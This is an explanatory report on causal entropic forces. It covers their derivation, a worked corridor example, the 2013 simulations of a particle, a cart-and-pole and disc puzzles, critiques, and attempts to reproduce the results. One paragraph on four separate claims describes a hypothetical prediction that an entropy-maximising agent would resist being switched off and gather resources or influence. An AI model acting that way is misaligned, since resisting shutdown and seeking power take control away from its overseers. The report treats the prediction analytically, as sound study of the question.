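# Causal entropic forces, empowerment and the idea of keeping future options open

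## What is a causal entropic force, and which ideas does it rest on?

A causal entropic force pushes a system towards states from which a greater variety of futures is possible. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer introduced the idea in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), published in *Physical Review Letters*. They proposed that such a force could produce adaptive behaviour, perhaps even intelligent behaviour, in simple physical systems without anyone giving them a goal.

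The simplest example in "Causal Entropic Forces" is a particle in a two-dimensional box. Random kicks from its surroundings keep it moving, as water molecules do with a grain of pollen (Brownian motion). The walls block many of the particle's possible routes over the next stretch of time when it is in a corner, and the fewest when it is in the middle. A computer calculates the direction in which the variety of possible routes grows fastest and pushes the simulated particle that way, so the particle moves to the middle of the box. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position also drifts towards the centre, but its most likely position stays where it began.

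A path here is a whole sequence of states over a stretch of time. The causal path entropy of a state measures how varied the paths starting from it are, and the causal entropic force points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest. The force depends on two chosen numbers. The causal horizon, τ, sets how far into the future the paths run, and the causal path temperature, T_c, sets the strength of the force. The paths come from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system would move under its physics and noise without a causal entropic force.

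Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the same method to a cart with a pole hanging from it, and the cart swung the pole upright and kept it there. In two other simulations, discs moved in ways that resembled tool use and cooperation.

### Entropy and entropic forces

Variety here means Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p ln p, the average of −ln p, and the natural logarithm gives it in nats. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386 nats. If one of the four has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy falls to 0.940 nats, because an observer can guess the outcome fairly well. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

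The formula applies to paths as well as single outcomes. Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, one leading to four exits and the other to a single exit. Someone who has gone through the first door and picks an exit at random has 1.386 nats of path entropy ahead, while someone who has gone through the second has none. A causal entropic force acting in the corridor would point towards the first door, regardless of what lies beyond the exits.

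The term "entropic force" comes from ordinary physics and relies on the distinction between microstates and macrostates. A microstate is a complete description of a system, such as the direction of every link in a polymer chain. A macrostate is a coarser description that many microstates can share, such as the distance between the chain's two ends. In a toy chain of four links that each point left or right, only one arrangement puts the chain's end four link-lengths to the right of its start. Four arrangements put it two link-lengths to the right, and six put it back at the start. If every arrangement is equally likely, the entropies of these macrostates are zero, ln 4 = 1.386 and ln 6 = 1.792, each multiplied by Boltzmann's constant, k_B, which converts nats into physical units.

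Random jostling therefore tends to shorten a stretched chain, because the chain has more short arrangements than long ones. Anyone who holds the ends apart feels a pull, even if all arrangements have the same energy. The pull is F = T∇S, the temperature T multiplied by the rate at which entropy S changes with position. In the toy chain, entropy rises by 1.386 k_B over the first two link-lengths of contraction and by only 0.405 k_B over the next two, so the pull weakens as the chain coils up.

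Wissner-Gross and Freer apply this equation to paths instead of arrangements at one instant. Each microstate is a path of duration τ, and each macrostate is the set of all paths that begin from the same present state. Causal path entropy replaces S, and T_c replaces T.

The analogy with the polymer is limited because collisions with the surrounding molecules pull a polymer's ends together without anything having to calculate the force. A causal entropic force depends on where the particle might be some seconds from now, so something has to work out those possible futures. In the simulations, a computer does this. For real agents, Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest internal Monte Carlo sampling, in which the agent draws many random futures from a learned model of its world. The force has the mathematical form of a physical force, but it is much less clear what would exert it in nature.

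### Markov processes, policies and channels

In a Markov process, the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. This makes the probability of a path easy to write down as the product of the probabilities of its steps. Wissner-Gross and Freer treat their noisy mechanical systems as Markov processes.

A Markov decision process adds an agent that chooses actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a starting distribution, a time horizon, a reward function and a discount factor. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later steps, so that whatever happens t steps ahead has weight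 γ^t. With γ = 0.9, an event ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one.

An absorbing state is one that an agent cannot leave, and theorists use it to model death, breakdown or shutdown. Such states matter a great deal when the goal is to maximise entropy. Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions at every step, each with a deterministic result. Each step then adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats of entropy, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted total over an endless future is 6.93 nats. In an absorbing state where only one action remains, the total is zero.

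Mutual information distinguishes controllable futures from random ones. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, or I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). If a person presses four buttons equally often and each button lights its own lamp, the mutual information between button and lamp is 1.386 nats. If a random lamp lights whichever button the person presses, the entropy of the lamps is still 1.386 nats, but the mutual information is zero.

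Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. If two of the four buttons share a lamp, pressing all four equally often conveys 1.040 nats. Pressing them so that each of the three lamps lights a third of the time conveys ln 3 = 1.099 nats, which is the capacity. Empowerment, another measure of open options, is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later states. Causal path entropy does not measure how much the agent's actions control those states, and noise can raise it.

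### Where the idea came from

Wissner-Gross and Freer begin their letter with hints from several fields that intelligence and entropy maximisation might be connected. These hints are of different kinds, and none is evidence that an intelligent agent maximises path entropy.

In cosmology, they point to work on why the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, is so small. In *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, Bousso, Harnik and colleagues assume that the constant varies between regions of a much larger universe and ask which values observers are likely to find. Because nobody can define an observer under unfamiliar physics, they don't count observers directly. They weight each possible universe by the entropy that matter produces within a causally connected region, since observation uses up free energy and so produces entropy. Most of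 that entropy comes from dust heated by stars, and the observed constant falls well within the range the method predicts. Entropy serves here as a proxy for the number of observers, and the argument doesn't require observers to maximise anything.

The geoscience background is the principle of maximum entropy production, which holds that a system with energy or matter flowing through it tends towards the steady state in which it produces entropy fastest. Martyushev's review describes the principle as extremely effective in various problems of non-equilibrium physics and also discusses its limitations. Wissner-Gross and Freer cite a 2010 article by the Earth scientist Axel Kleidon, which applied the second law of thermodynamics to life and the planet. Kleidon revisits that article in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, Life and Earth's Planetary Machinery Revisited* (2024), where he writes that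 the matter is "less about entropy itself and how it is increased" than about the limits entropy places on work. His figures also count against a simple reading of the principle, since natural ecosystems typically turn less than 3% of the incoming light energy into chemical energy, while the thermodynamic limit is roughly 18%. Kleidon attributes the gap to the rate at which plants can exchange carbon dioxide and water vapour with the air, which thermodynamics limits only indirectly.

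A closer precursor is the physicist Roderick Dewar's work on the statistics of whole trajectories. *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem, maximum entropy production* derives a probability for each microscopic path that a system in a steady state could take. This probability grows exponentially with the entropy produced along the path. Wissner-Gross and Freer describe causal path entropy as a special case of Dewar's path entropy, restricted so that the macrostate is always the present state. This restriction lets them take a gradient with respect to the present state and treat the result as a force on the system.

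Wissner-Gross and Freer take the principle of maximum causal entropy from computer science. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, wanted to predict what a person or machine will do next when information arrives bit by bit. Their method picks the least committed prediction that still matches the observed behaviour. It adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what has happened so far, and deliberately leaves out the randomness of the world's responses. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of action entropy and state-transition entropy, and that maximising this sum creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal path entropy does not separate the two. The 2013 formulation has no actions, and its randomness comes from a simulated heat bath.

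The word "causal" has a different meaning in each of these works. Bousso and colleagues use it for a region of spacetime across which matter can interact. Ziebart and colleagues use it for the rule that future states cannot influence earlier actions. Wissner-Gross and Freer use it to mean that every path they count follows from the present state.

*Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* (2013) claims that their letter's main relations had appeared a decade earlier, in a simpler model of moving particles that form an elastic body.

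### Path entropy and disorder

Causal path entropy measures uncertainty about what a system will do next. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) accordingly treats the causal entropic principle as an argument from "maximum ignorance" about which of the available paths an agent will take. Thermodynamic entropy is a different quantity, which concerns heat and the present condition of matter. When a body absorbs heat reversibly, its thermodynamic entropy rises by the heat divided by the temperature, so a body at 300 kelvin that takes in 300 joules gains one joule per kelvin. *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021) applies this relation to air and seawater. Many readers know entropy as disorder and confuse the two kinds, and so take the proposal to mean that intelligent systems create disorder.

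An orderly state can have high causal path entropy. A pole balanced upright on a cart is in an orderly and precarious position, but Wissner-Gross and Freer attribute its high path entropy to how easily it can swing from there to any other angle. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) reports that maximising causal path entropy also produced self-organised spatial patterns in populations of simulated agents. None of this breaks the second law of thermodynamics. As the physicist Erwin Schrödinger pointed out in 1944, an organism stays ordered by taking in low-entropy food and giving off high-entropy waste. A motor that balances a pole similarly gives off heat.

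The confusion comes partly from the 2013 letter. It multiplies path entropy by Boltzmann's constant, which gives it the units of thermodynamic entropy, and introduces the idea as a way to "maximize entropy production between the present and a future time horizon". The equation that follows instead measures the spread of a probability distribution over paths. Hewitt's 2013 press account, *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, repeated the language of entropy production, but also explained that the count covers arrangements a system could pass through on the way to its possible future states.

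### Four separate claims

Discussions of causal entropic forces often fail to distinguish between a definition, a control method, a theory of intelligence and a prediction about power. Each needs different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

A causal entropic force is defined mathematically, by taking a distribution over future paths for each present state, computing its entropy, and taking the gradient. No experiment on animals or robots could refute this definition, but it could turn out to be incomplete or to give a force of zero in the cases that interest people. *Comment* (2013) raises the zero-force objection for systems whose noise is the same in every state.

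To use the proposal as a method of control, a programmer can have a machine estimate which movement keeps the most futures open and then make that movement. Hewitt mentions walking robots as a possible use. This is engineering, so the test is whether the machine does something useful, how much computation it needs, and whether other controllers do it better. A balancing cart would be a success even if no living thing works the same way.

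A theory of intelligence has to meet a much harder standard. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that causal entropic forces might be the basis for a "general – and potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Supporting that would require evidence from people and animals, and cases in which keeping futures open predicts their behaviour better than a specific goal does. Some researchers who like the general approach think entropy is not enough by itself. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) argues that goal-directed behaviour like that of complex organisms appears only if entropy is maximised under the constraint that the agent continues to exist as something distinct from its surroundings.

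The prediction about power is that an agent built to maximise path entropy would resist being switched off and would gather resources or influence, because both keep more futures open. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not make this prediction. They come nearest to it when they describe agents as "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources, and mention a possible survival advantage. The prediction does not depend on the theory of intelligence, since engineers could build such an agent even if no animal resembles one. It does depend on whose paths the agent counts, how far ahead it looks, and whether shutdown ends the paths in its model, details that the slogan about open options leaves out.

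## How is the force derived and calculated?

Wissner-Gross and Freer derive the force in eleven numbered equations. The first four define it for any system that noise can send along different paths. The other seven develop the definition into a form that lets a computer calculate the force for a mechanical system in contact with a heat bath.

### From paths to a force

Equation 1 is the ordinary entropic force, F = T∇S. The derivation then uses paths instead of arrangements as microstates. Each path x(t) runs from time 0 to time τ, and all paths that start from the same state form one macrostate.

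Equation 2 defines the causal path entropy of a macrostate X:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

This is Shannon's formula with an integral over whole paths in place of a sum over outcomes. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t), given its starting state. Equation 3 gives this probability by adding up over all the ways the surroundings can behave during that time. Variety in the surroundings therefore adds to the entropy only if it makes the system move differently.

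Equation 4 gives the force at the present state X₀:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

The force depends only on differences in path entropy between neighbouring starting states. Even where path entropy is high, the force is zero if the neighbouring states have just as much.

### A corridor of five cells

A small example illustrates the definition. Its figures were calculated for this report and do not come from the 2013 letter. A walker stands in a corridor of five cells. At each tick it steps left, steps right or stays put, choosing with equal probability among the moves the walls allow. It has two possible moves in an end cell and three in any other cell.

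Suppose the horizon is two ticks. From the middle cell the walker has three choices at each tick, so there are nine paths with a probability of 1/9 each, and the path entropy is ln 9 = 2.197 nats. From an end cell there are five paths. The two that begin with staying put have a probability of 1/4 each and the three that begin with a step inwards have 1/6 each, so the entropy is 1.589 nats. From the cell next to the end there are eight paths, and the entropy is 2.062 nats.

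These numbers are quicker to calculate one step at a time. As Hilbert Kappen's *Comment* points out, the path entropy of a Markov process is the entropy of the first step plus the expected entropy of each later step. From the end cell, the first step contributes ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The second contributes ln 2 or ln 3 with equal probability, for an average of 0.896 nats. The same rule gives the values for other horizons.

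| Ticks counted | End cell | Next cell | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 2 | 1.589 | 2.062 | 2.197 |
| 3 | 2.519 | 3.048 | 3.206 |

With a two-tick horizon, entropy rises all the way from either end to the middle, so the push is towards the middle. With a one-tick horizon, a walker next to the end cell gets no push inwards, because the wall does not limit its first move. A longer horizon brings more distant walls into the calculation, but the effect levels off. The difference in entropy between the middle cell and its neighbour is 0.135 nats at two ticks and 0.158 at three, and it never exceeds 0.187 at any horizon. Late in a long walk, the walker's position barely depends on where it started, so each extra tick adds about the same entropy for every starting cell.

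The calculation uses the entropy of the walker's paths, which is easily confused with the entropy of its final positions. After two ticks, the final-position entropies are 1.028, 1.301 and 1.523 nats, which give a force in the same direction as the path entropies do. Over a long horizon, the walker's final position becomes almost independent of its starting cell, so a force based on final positions approaches zero, while the force based on paths levels off at a positive value.

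Weighting the paths differently would also change the numbers. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* interprets the causal entropic principle as giving every available future path the same probability, so the chance of a move is proportional to the number of paths it opens. From the cell next to the end, a walker following that rule would step towards the end with a probability of 2/8, because two of the eight paths start that way, whereas the walker in the table does so with a probability of 1/3. Equation 2 takes its probabilities from the passive dynamics, under which the paths need not be equally likely.

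### The heat bath and equation 11

The corridor walker moves at random by definition, but a cart or a disc needs a source of noise. Wissner-Gross and Freer use a heat bath, an idealised environment at temperature T_r. The bath acts only on the forced degrees of freedom, the coordinates that the causal entropic force will push. In the cart-and-pole system, the bath acts on the cart, so noise reaches the pole only through the cart's motion.

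Time is divided into short periods of length ε. At the start of each period, the forced coordinate j receives a random push f_j, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, which stays constant until the period ends. A friction force of −p_j/ε, where p_j is the momentum at the start of the period, removes exactly that momentum by the end. The new momentum comes from the random push and from internal forces h_j, such as gravity. The push has a variance of m_j k_B T_r/ε², which gives a body of mass m_j the usual thermal spread of momentum at temperature T_r. The letter calls this repeated replacement of momentum rethermalising.

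Equation 5 gives the force on coordinate j as T_c multiplied by the derivative of S_c with respect to the starting position q_j(0). Equation 6 takes that derivative inside the integral. Differentiating −Pr ln Pr gives two terms, and one drops out because the probabilities of all the paths from any given state add up to 1. All that remains is to find how the probability of a path changes when its starting point shifts slightly.

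The heat bath makes this easy to answer. Nothing random happens within a period and each new push is independent of the earlier ones, so a path is a Markov chain of N = τ/ε steps. Equation 7 writes its probability as a product:

Pr(x(t) | x(0)) = Pr(x(ε) | x(0)) × Pr(x(2ε) | x(ε)) × … × Pr(x(Nε) | x((N−1)ε))

Only the first factor contains the starting state, so the derivative in equation 8 leaves every later factor unchanged, and only the factor for the first period needs to be differentiated.

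If ε is short enough for the internal forces to stay nearly constant, ordinary mechanics gives the position at the end of that period, which is equation 9:

q_j(ε) = q_j(0) + p_j(0)ε/(2m_j) + (f_j(0) + h_j(0))ε²/(2m_j)

The only random quantity on the right is f_j(0). The position therefore follows a bell curve with a variance of k_B T_r ε²/(4m_j). Shifting the start a little to the right changes the probability as much as shifting the end point a little to the left. From the slope of the bell curve, equation 10 finds that the derivative is 2f_j(0)/(k_B T_r) times the probability itself. Putting this back into equation 6 cancels Boltzmann's constant and gives equation 11:

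F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

A computer simulates many paths of duration τ in which the heat bath pushes the system at random. For each path, it multiplies the first random push by −ln Pr for that path. It then averages these products over all the paths and multiplies the average by 2T_c/T_r. Since the first pushes average to zero, the products cancel out unless pushes in one direction tend to lead to more varied paths.

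One path can measure variety because a push that leads to a place with many continuations has its probability divided among them, so each continuation is improbable and has a large −ln Pr. In the corridor, take a walker next to the left-hand end. If it first steps left, each resulting path has a probability of 1/6, and −ln Pr is 1.792. If it stays or steps right, each path has a probability of 1/9, and −ln Pr is 2.197. If a step left counts as −1 and a step right as +1, the average first step, weighted by −ln Pr, is (2.197 − 1.792)/3 = 0.135, a push towards the middle. From the middle cell, all the weights are equal and the average is zero.

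The paths in equation 11 include every coordinate of the system, even those that the force doesn't push, so the force on the cart can depend on how the pole might move. But the path probabilities leave out the causal entropic force itself. They assume that only the heat bath and the internal forces will move the cart, even though the causal entropic force will keep pushing it. The force therefore leads towards states whose passive futures are varied, and these may differ a great deal from what happens to the system under the force.

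Kappen's *Comment* disputes that the integral is anything other than zero for a heat bath whose noise is the same in every state.

### When the force vanishes, and when it does something interesting

Wissner-Gross and Freer list three limits in which the force is zero. The first is translational symmetry. In an endless, featureless space, moving the starting point moves every path with it and changes no probabilities, so the entropy has no slope. Their simulations avoid this by confining the system to a bounded region. The second is when τ approaches zero, because paths have no time to diverge. The third is when both the system and its environment are deterministic, because each state then has only one possible future, however many different places the system could in principle reach.

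"Causal Entropic Forces" describes the force as completely determined by two free parameters, T_c and τ. This is true only once the passive dynamics are fixed. Equation 11 also contains T_r, and the path probabilities depend on ε, the walls and which coordinates the bath disturbs.

The force is proportional to T_c, so doubling T_c doubles the force everywhere, and setting it to zero leaves only the passive dynamics. Wissner-Gross and Freer also interpret T_c as the rate at which paths in an imaginary collection turn into one another, as a polymer chain moves between its arrangements. Changing τ can alter the direction of the force as well as its size, depending on which obstacles and opportunities lie within reach.

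In all four simulated systems, non-trivial behaviour appeared when two conditions held. The energy of the forcing, k_B T_c, had to exceed the characteristic energy of the system's internal dynamics, which for the cart and pole is the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The horizon τ also had to be longer than the system's characteristic time, such as the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

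Take a 100-gram weight on a light rod one metre long. Raising it from the lowest point to the highest takes 1.96 joules, and k_B T_c exceeds that only if T_c is above about 1.4 × 10²³ kelvin. A number that large makes sense only as a setting for the strength of the calculated force, not as a physical temperature. The time horizon must also be longer than about 1.2 seconds, which is how long the weight takes to swing through a semicircle when released from the horizontal.

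### Estimating the force from sampled futures

Nobody can exactly evaluate an integral over every path of a cart and pole, so it is usually estimated by Monte Carlo, as an average over a limited number of simulated paths. According to *Entropically Driven Agents*, a cognitive agent in earlier work estimates S_c at its current state and then follows the gradient, which also requires some knowledge of the entropy at neighbouring points. Equation 11 avoids this requirement because all its sampled paths start from the present state.

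Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, apply a version of this method to a crowd of simulated agents. For each agent, the program simulates hypothetical random trajectories of duration τ, keeping everything around the agent fixed in its present position. It multiplies the first random push of each trajectory by ln(Ω/⟨Ω⟩), where Ω is the trajectory's "volume", defined so that improbable trajectories have large volumes, and ⟨Ω⟩ is the average volume. It then averages the products and scales them by a ratio of two temperatures (equation 11). Dividing by the average volume makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected force, because the first pushes average to zero.

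The volume is hard to calculate, so Hornischer and colleagues approximate it by the squared radius of gyration, which is the average squared distance of a trajectory's points from their centre. This is quick to compute, but it changes the quantity being measured, since a trajectory that spreads widely scores highly whatever its probability. An agent steered this way moves towards open space, which is often, but not necessarily, where path entropy is highest.

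Other programs depart from equation 11 in different ways. An independent attempt to reimplement Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle-in-a-box experiment samples 200 random walks by default. It estimates how likely each end point is with kernel density estimation, which spreads every sampled point into a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps, and then moves the particle towards the most likely end point. Equation 11 instead uses whole paths and gives the less probable ones more weight. *Fractal AI* (Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, 2018) stays closer to the structure of equation 11. It takes the set of all paths of length τ from the present state, called a causal cone, divides it by first action, and scores each action by the futures it leads to. When actions are continuous, the program carries out the average action, weighted by these scores. But the scores also include a reward, so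 the program can prefer one of two equally open futures.

Calculating the force takes more computation as τ grows, most obviously because there are more paths. From the middle of the corridor there are 9 paths of two ticks, 28,821 of ten ticks and about 668 million of twenty. In a world this small, Kappen's sum over steps avoids listing them, because each additional tick requires only one new value per cell. A system with many continuous coordinates has too many states to store a value for each, so sampling is the practical choice.

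Sampling uses only some of the possible paths, but longer paths still take more work. Each path takes τ/ε simulated steps, so computing a single push from 200 paths of 100 steps takes 20,000 steps, and the computer has to start again when the system moves. Longer paths also make the estimates noisier. In the corridor, −ln Pr is a sum with one term per tick. Over long horizons its scatter grows roughly as the square root of τ, while the entropy difference that produces the push stops growing. Keeping the same accuracy then requires a number of paths proportional to τ, and since the length of each path is also proportional to τ, the total work grows roughly as τ².

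These calculations require the probability of each step. They can be much harder if only recordings of past behaviour are available. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) describes the difference for a related quantity, entropy production, in processes whose next step depends on their whole history. Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling is enough when the model's own probabilities are available, but estimating entropy production from data alone requires a sample whose size grows combinatorially with the length of that history, unless one makes extra assumptions about the process.

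A Markov process is easier to learn because only its present state matters for predicting what comes next. An agent that sees only part of its world loses this advantage because, as Kappen's *Comment* notes, the visible part of a Markov system generally isn't Markov on its own. An agent that samples futures from a learned model, as Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest, would have to learn the probability of each step before it could calculate any force. Over a long horizon, small errors in the model could outweigh the small entropy differences that determine the force's direction.

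## What did the 2013 simulations do, and can they be reproduced?

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied equation 11 to four simulated systems. They chose two, a particle in a box and a cart and pole, as illustrations. They added two puzzles, about tool use and cooperation, because both abilities belong to what some psychologists and anthropologists call the human "cognitive niche". On this theory, humans evolved an unusual combination of mental traits because it let them adapt to competitors faster than natural selection could.

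### The particle and the pole

In the first system, the force acted on the particle in both dimensions of the box. It pushed the particle to the centre, which Wissner-Gross and Freer describe as the farthest position overall from the walls.

In the second system, the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the hanging pole up and kept it upright, with small changes of angle that reminded Wissner-Gross and Freer of how a standing person sways. They used this system partly because a pole balanced on a moving cart is a standard model of walking on two legs.

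An upright pole can easily swing to any other angle, but that is only part of their explanation. A pole that whirled round and round would also pass through every angle, but it would keep turning in the same direction, so its possible angular momenta would be less varied. Momentum matters because a falling pole keeps the energy of its fall until friction drains it, and that energy can carry it back up. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) leaves momentum out and explains the balancing by the futures that the system would lose if the pole fell.

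Wissner-Gross and Freer call their explanations heuristic. Their letter doesn't give the path entropy for an upright, a hanging and a whirling pole, although comparing the three values would test the explanation directly.

Earlier experiments had shown that noise acting on an inverted pendulum can help stabilise it. Wissner-Gross and Freer claim to go further because possible future noise, which their simulation uses only to calculate the force, also swings the pole up. Control engineers routinely build machines that swing up a pole, but this simulation is new in that nobody specified the upright position as the target.

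### Two puzzles from animal research

The tool puzzle has three discs and a tube. Disc I represents an animal and is the only disc the force pushes. It is too large to enter the tube. Disc II, a possible tool, starts outside the tube and is small enough to enter it. Disc III, the object of interest, starts in a fixed position inside. In the simulation, disc I hit disc II, which entered the tube and knocked disc III loose. Disc I could then reach disc III and push it about, which Wissner-Gross and Freer compare to play.

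In the cooperation puzzle, discs I and II represent two animals in separate compartments, each with a lightweight disc that serves as a handle. A string joins the two handles and winds around a horizontal bar, which can move up and down. Disc III rests on the bar, out of reach of both animals. Separate causal entropic forces acted on discs I and II. The two discs lined up and pushed down on their handles together, which pulled disc III towards the compartments. Discs I and II then both pushed it around.

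Wissner-Gross and Freer attribute the cooperation to the greater variety of paths that became accessible once the discs could collide with disc III. The tool puzzle works in the same way. Both explanations depend on equation 11 counting the movements of the whole system. Disc III adds no variety until it is loose and can end up in many places, so the force favours movements that free it. If the calculation counted only disc I's own movements, freeing disc III would matter only insofar as collisions with it changed those movements. The programmers chose to count disc III's movements, though they never specified freeing it as a goal.

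This rule also limits what the second puzzle can show about cooperation. Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the two discs as being forced independently, with no central controller. But if the simulation follows equation 11 as written, both forces depend on the variety of paths open to the whole system, so they never push the discs toward conflicting outcomes. The puzzle lacks the temptation to let the other party do the work, which is present in many of the hard cases of cooperation among animals and people.

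### How much the set-up contributes

Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag forces in the cooperation puzzle so that pulling both ends of the string at once produced a much larger downward force on disc III than pulling one end, or pulling both at different times. Synchronised pulling therefore increases path entropy far more. This is reasonable for a test of cooperation, since a puzzle that one disc could easily solve alone wouldn't test it. However, the result depends on the chosen values, and the letter doesn't report what happened with other masses or weaker drag.

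The two discs also started in asymmetric positions, which made the puzzle harder. They had to coordinate when they began to push, or the string would slide out of reach of one of them. The asymmetry also rules out the explanation that two identical discs under identical rules could have moved together simply because their situations were mirror images.

Disc I has few ways to fail in the tool puzzle, because there is only one loose object, which fits the tube, and one object inside the tube to hit. A harder version could include several loose discs of different sizes, only one of which fits. A useful control would run the same puzzle with the heat bath alone, to measure how often random jostling frees disc III. Such controls matter more for the puzzles than for the box, where ordinary diffusion is an obvious comparison and Wissner-Gross and Freer describe how it would differ. In the letter,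 they don't report such a comparison for the puzzles.

The letter also omits how many times each simulation was run, how often it succeeded, how long it took, the values of T_c and τ, and the number of sampled paths. It illustrates each system with pictures and one movie. It refers readers to the Supplemental Material for details of the systems and calculations and for control experiments. Wissner-Gross links to that material from his website.

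Success rates matter because the calculation relies on random sampling. The sampled futures contain only passive motion, so the force can favour solving the puzzle only if random jostling solves it in at least some of them. Suppose that disc III comes loose in one random path out of a hundred. A sample of 200 paths will then miss every such path about 13% of the time. If disc III comes loose in only one path out of a thousand, the sample will miss them all about 82% of the time. Repeating the calculation as the discs move gives more chances to find such a path, but one successful movie isn't enough to establish how reliable the method is.

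The treatment of walls could also change the results. In their derivation, Wissner-Gross and Freer assign zero probability to any path that leaves the allowed region. A programmer can implement this by making the particle bounce off the wall, or by discarding any path that crosses the wall and drawing another. The two methods can give different path probabilities near the wall, where the particle's push towards the centre is supposed to originate. According to Kappen's *Comment*, Wissner-Gross and Freer state that collisions with the walls are elastic in all their examples, so the particle bounces off without losing energy.

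### Did the labels come afterwards?

In 2013, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* objected to how Wissner-Gross presented the tool puzzle in a video. The commenter argued that one could run any simulation, see where the discs ended up, and only then name them a hand, a tool and a piece of food, so that almost any outcome could look like something an intelligent creature would want.

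The objection is too strong. Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled the tool puzzle on published tests with chimpanzees and crows, and the cooperation puzzle on tests in which pairs of chimpanzees, rooks or elephants pull both ends of a rope to bring an object within reach. Those tests already defined success as getting the object. Wissner-Gross and Freer also didn't program this goal into the simulation, and a force that merely stirred the discs around could have failed to achieve it.

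An animal in one of these tests usually works for food, and it may ignore a tube with a pebble in it. The force would push disc I to free a worthless object as readily as a useful one if both added the same variety of paths. The simulations therefore reproduce the movements that solve the test, but not an animal's reason for making them. Wissner-Gross and Freer also don't mention any other puzzles or layouts that the force failed to solve, so it's unclear whether there were any.

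The same commenter also argued that any program that maximises some quantity will solve some problems, and that much of the intelligence may lie in choosing a quantity that happens to solve the right ones. The animal tests don't resolve this objection. Another participant compared the result to a program that plays Nintendo games by choosing whatever action most increases a value in the console's memory over a short time. That program did very well at some games, but the participant doubted that it could become a general player. Inside Science quotes Wissner-Gross as saying that his software, Entropica, determines its own objective. More accurately, the objective is always to increase path entropy, and the programmers don't add another for each task.

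### Attempts to reproduce the results

No one appears to have published a systematic replication of the four simulations, which would run each system many times with the original settings, vary the settings, and report failures as well as successes. Wissner-Gross and Freer said in their letter that they would make their general-purpose simulation software available on a website. The independent attempts described below come from hobbyists and programmers who shared their work online, and they cover only the particle in a box or different systems from the original four.

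The blog that contains *Gain feelings* (2014) describes simulated karts and rockets steered by an algorithm that generates many possible futures. The simplest version gave every future the same score, and the blogger found that the kart drove quite nicely but clearly not optimally. The blogger then added goals, such as going fast or avoiding damage. In the most impressive video, which used the full set of goals, six rockets flew among 50 falling asteroids and only one rocket was hit. The experiment suggests that generating varied futures can be useful for steering, but it provides little evidence about whether path entropy alone would produce the 2013 results.

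Academic work has also moved on to other systems or quantities. Hornischer and colleagues studied crowds of agents. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) includes a cart-and-pole experiment in which one agent maximises empowerment.

The clearest positive result for the particle in a box comes from a short web page, *Notes On Entropic Forcing*. It describes a third party's Python program, which the page's author adapted to run on a newer version of Python. The particle moved to the centre of the box and stayed near it. The program proposes several first actions, follows each with random actions for a fixed number of steps, and estimates how crowded the end points are. It then combines the first actions, giving a negative weight to those that lead to crowded regions. This reproduces the behaviour in the 2013 movie, but the program measures the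 variety of end points instead of whole paths. The page doesn't report how many runs it took.

The GitHub user dyth has had less success with the 2017 reimplementation that moves the particle towards its most likely end point. According to dyth's README of November 2024, the computed arrow pointed the wrong way, and dyth concluded that the code contained an error.

The error might have been a missing minus sign, as the corridor example illustrates. For a walker next to the left-hand end, with a horizon of two ticks, the average probability of the cell where the walk ends is 0.333 after a first step left, because the wall keeps such walks crowded together, and 0.241 after a first step right. If a first step left counts as −1 and a first step right as +1, weighting the first steps by these probabilities gives an average of −0.031, a push towards the wall. Reversing the sign gives an equally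 strong push towards the middle. The program in *Notes On Entropic Forcing* has this minus sign, but the November description of dyth's program lacks it.

By December 2024, dyth had changed the method to compare whole paths. According to the updated README, the program joins all the positions in a random walk into one long list of numbers. It then uses principal component analysis to keep the few combinations of those numbers that differ most between paths, and estimates how densely the sampled paths are packed. This is closer to equation 11, but the particle still didn't move to the centre. In the README, dyth wrote that the code "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably", didn't know why, and asked for help.

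There are at least three possible reasons. The new code may contain another mistake. The estimate may be too crude, because it reduces the 200 position coordinates of a 100-step path in two dimensions to a few combinations, which may lose the small differences that determine the push. Or there may be no push, as Kappen argues for systems whose noise is the same everywhere. Sampling many more paths would help to tell these apart, because the random error in an accurate estimate would shrink, while a real push towards the centre would remain.

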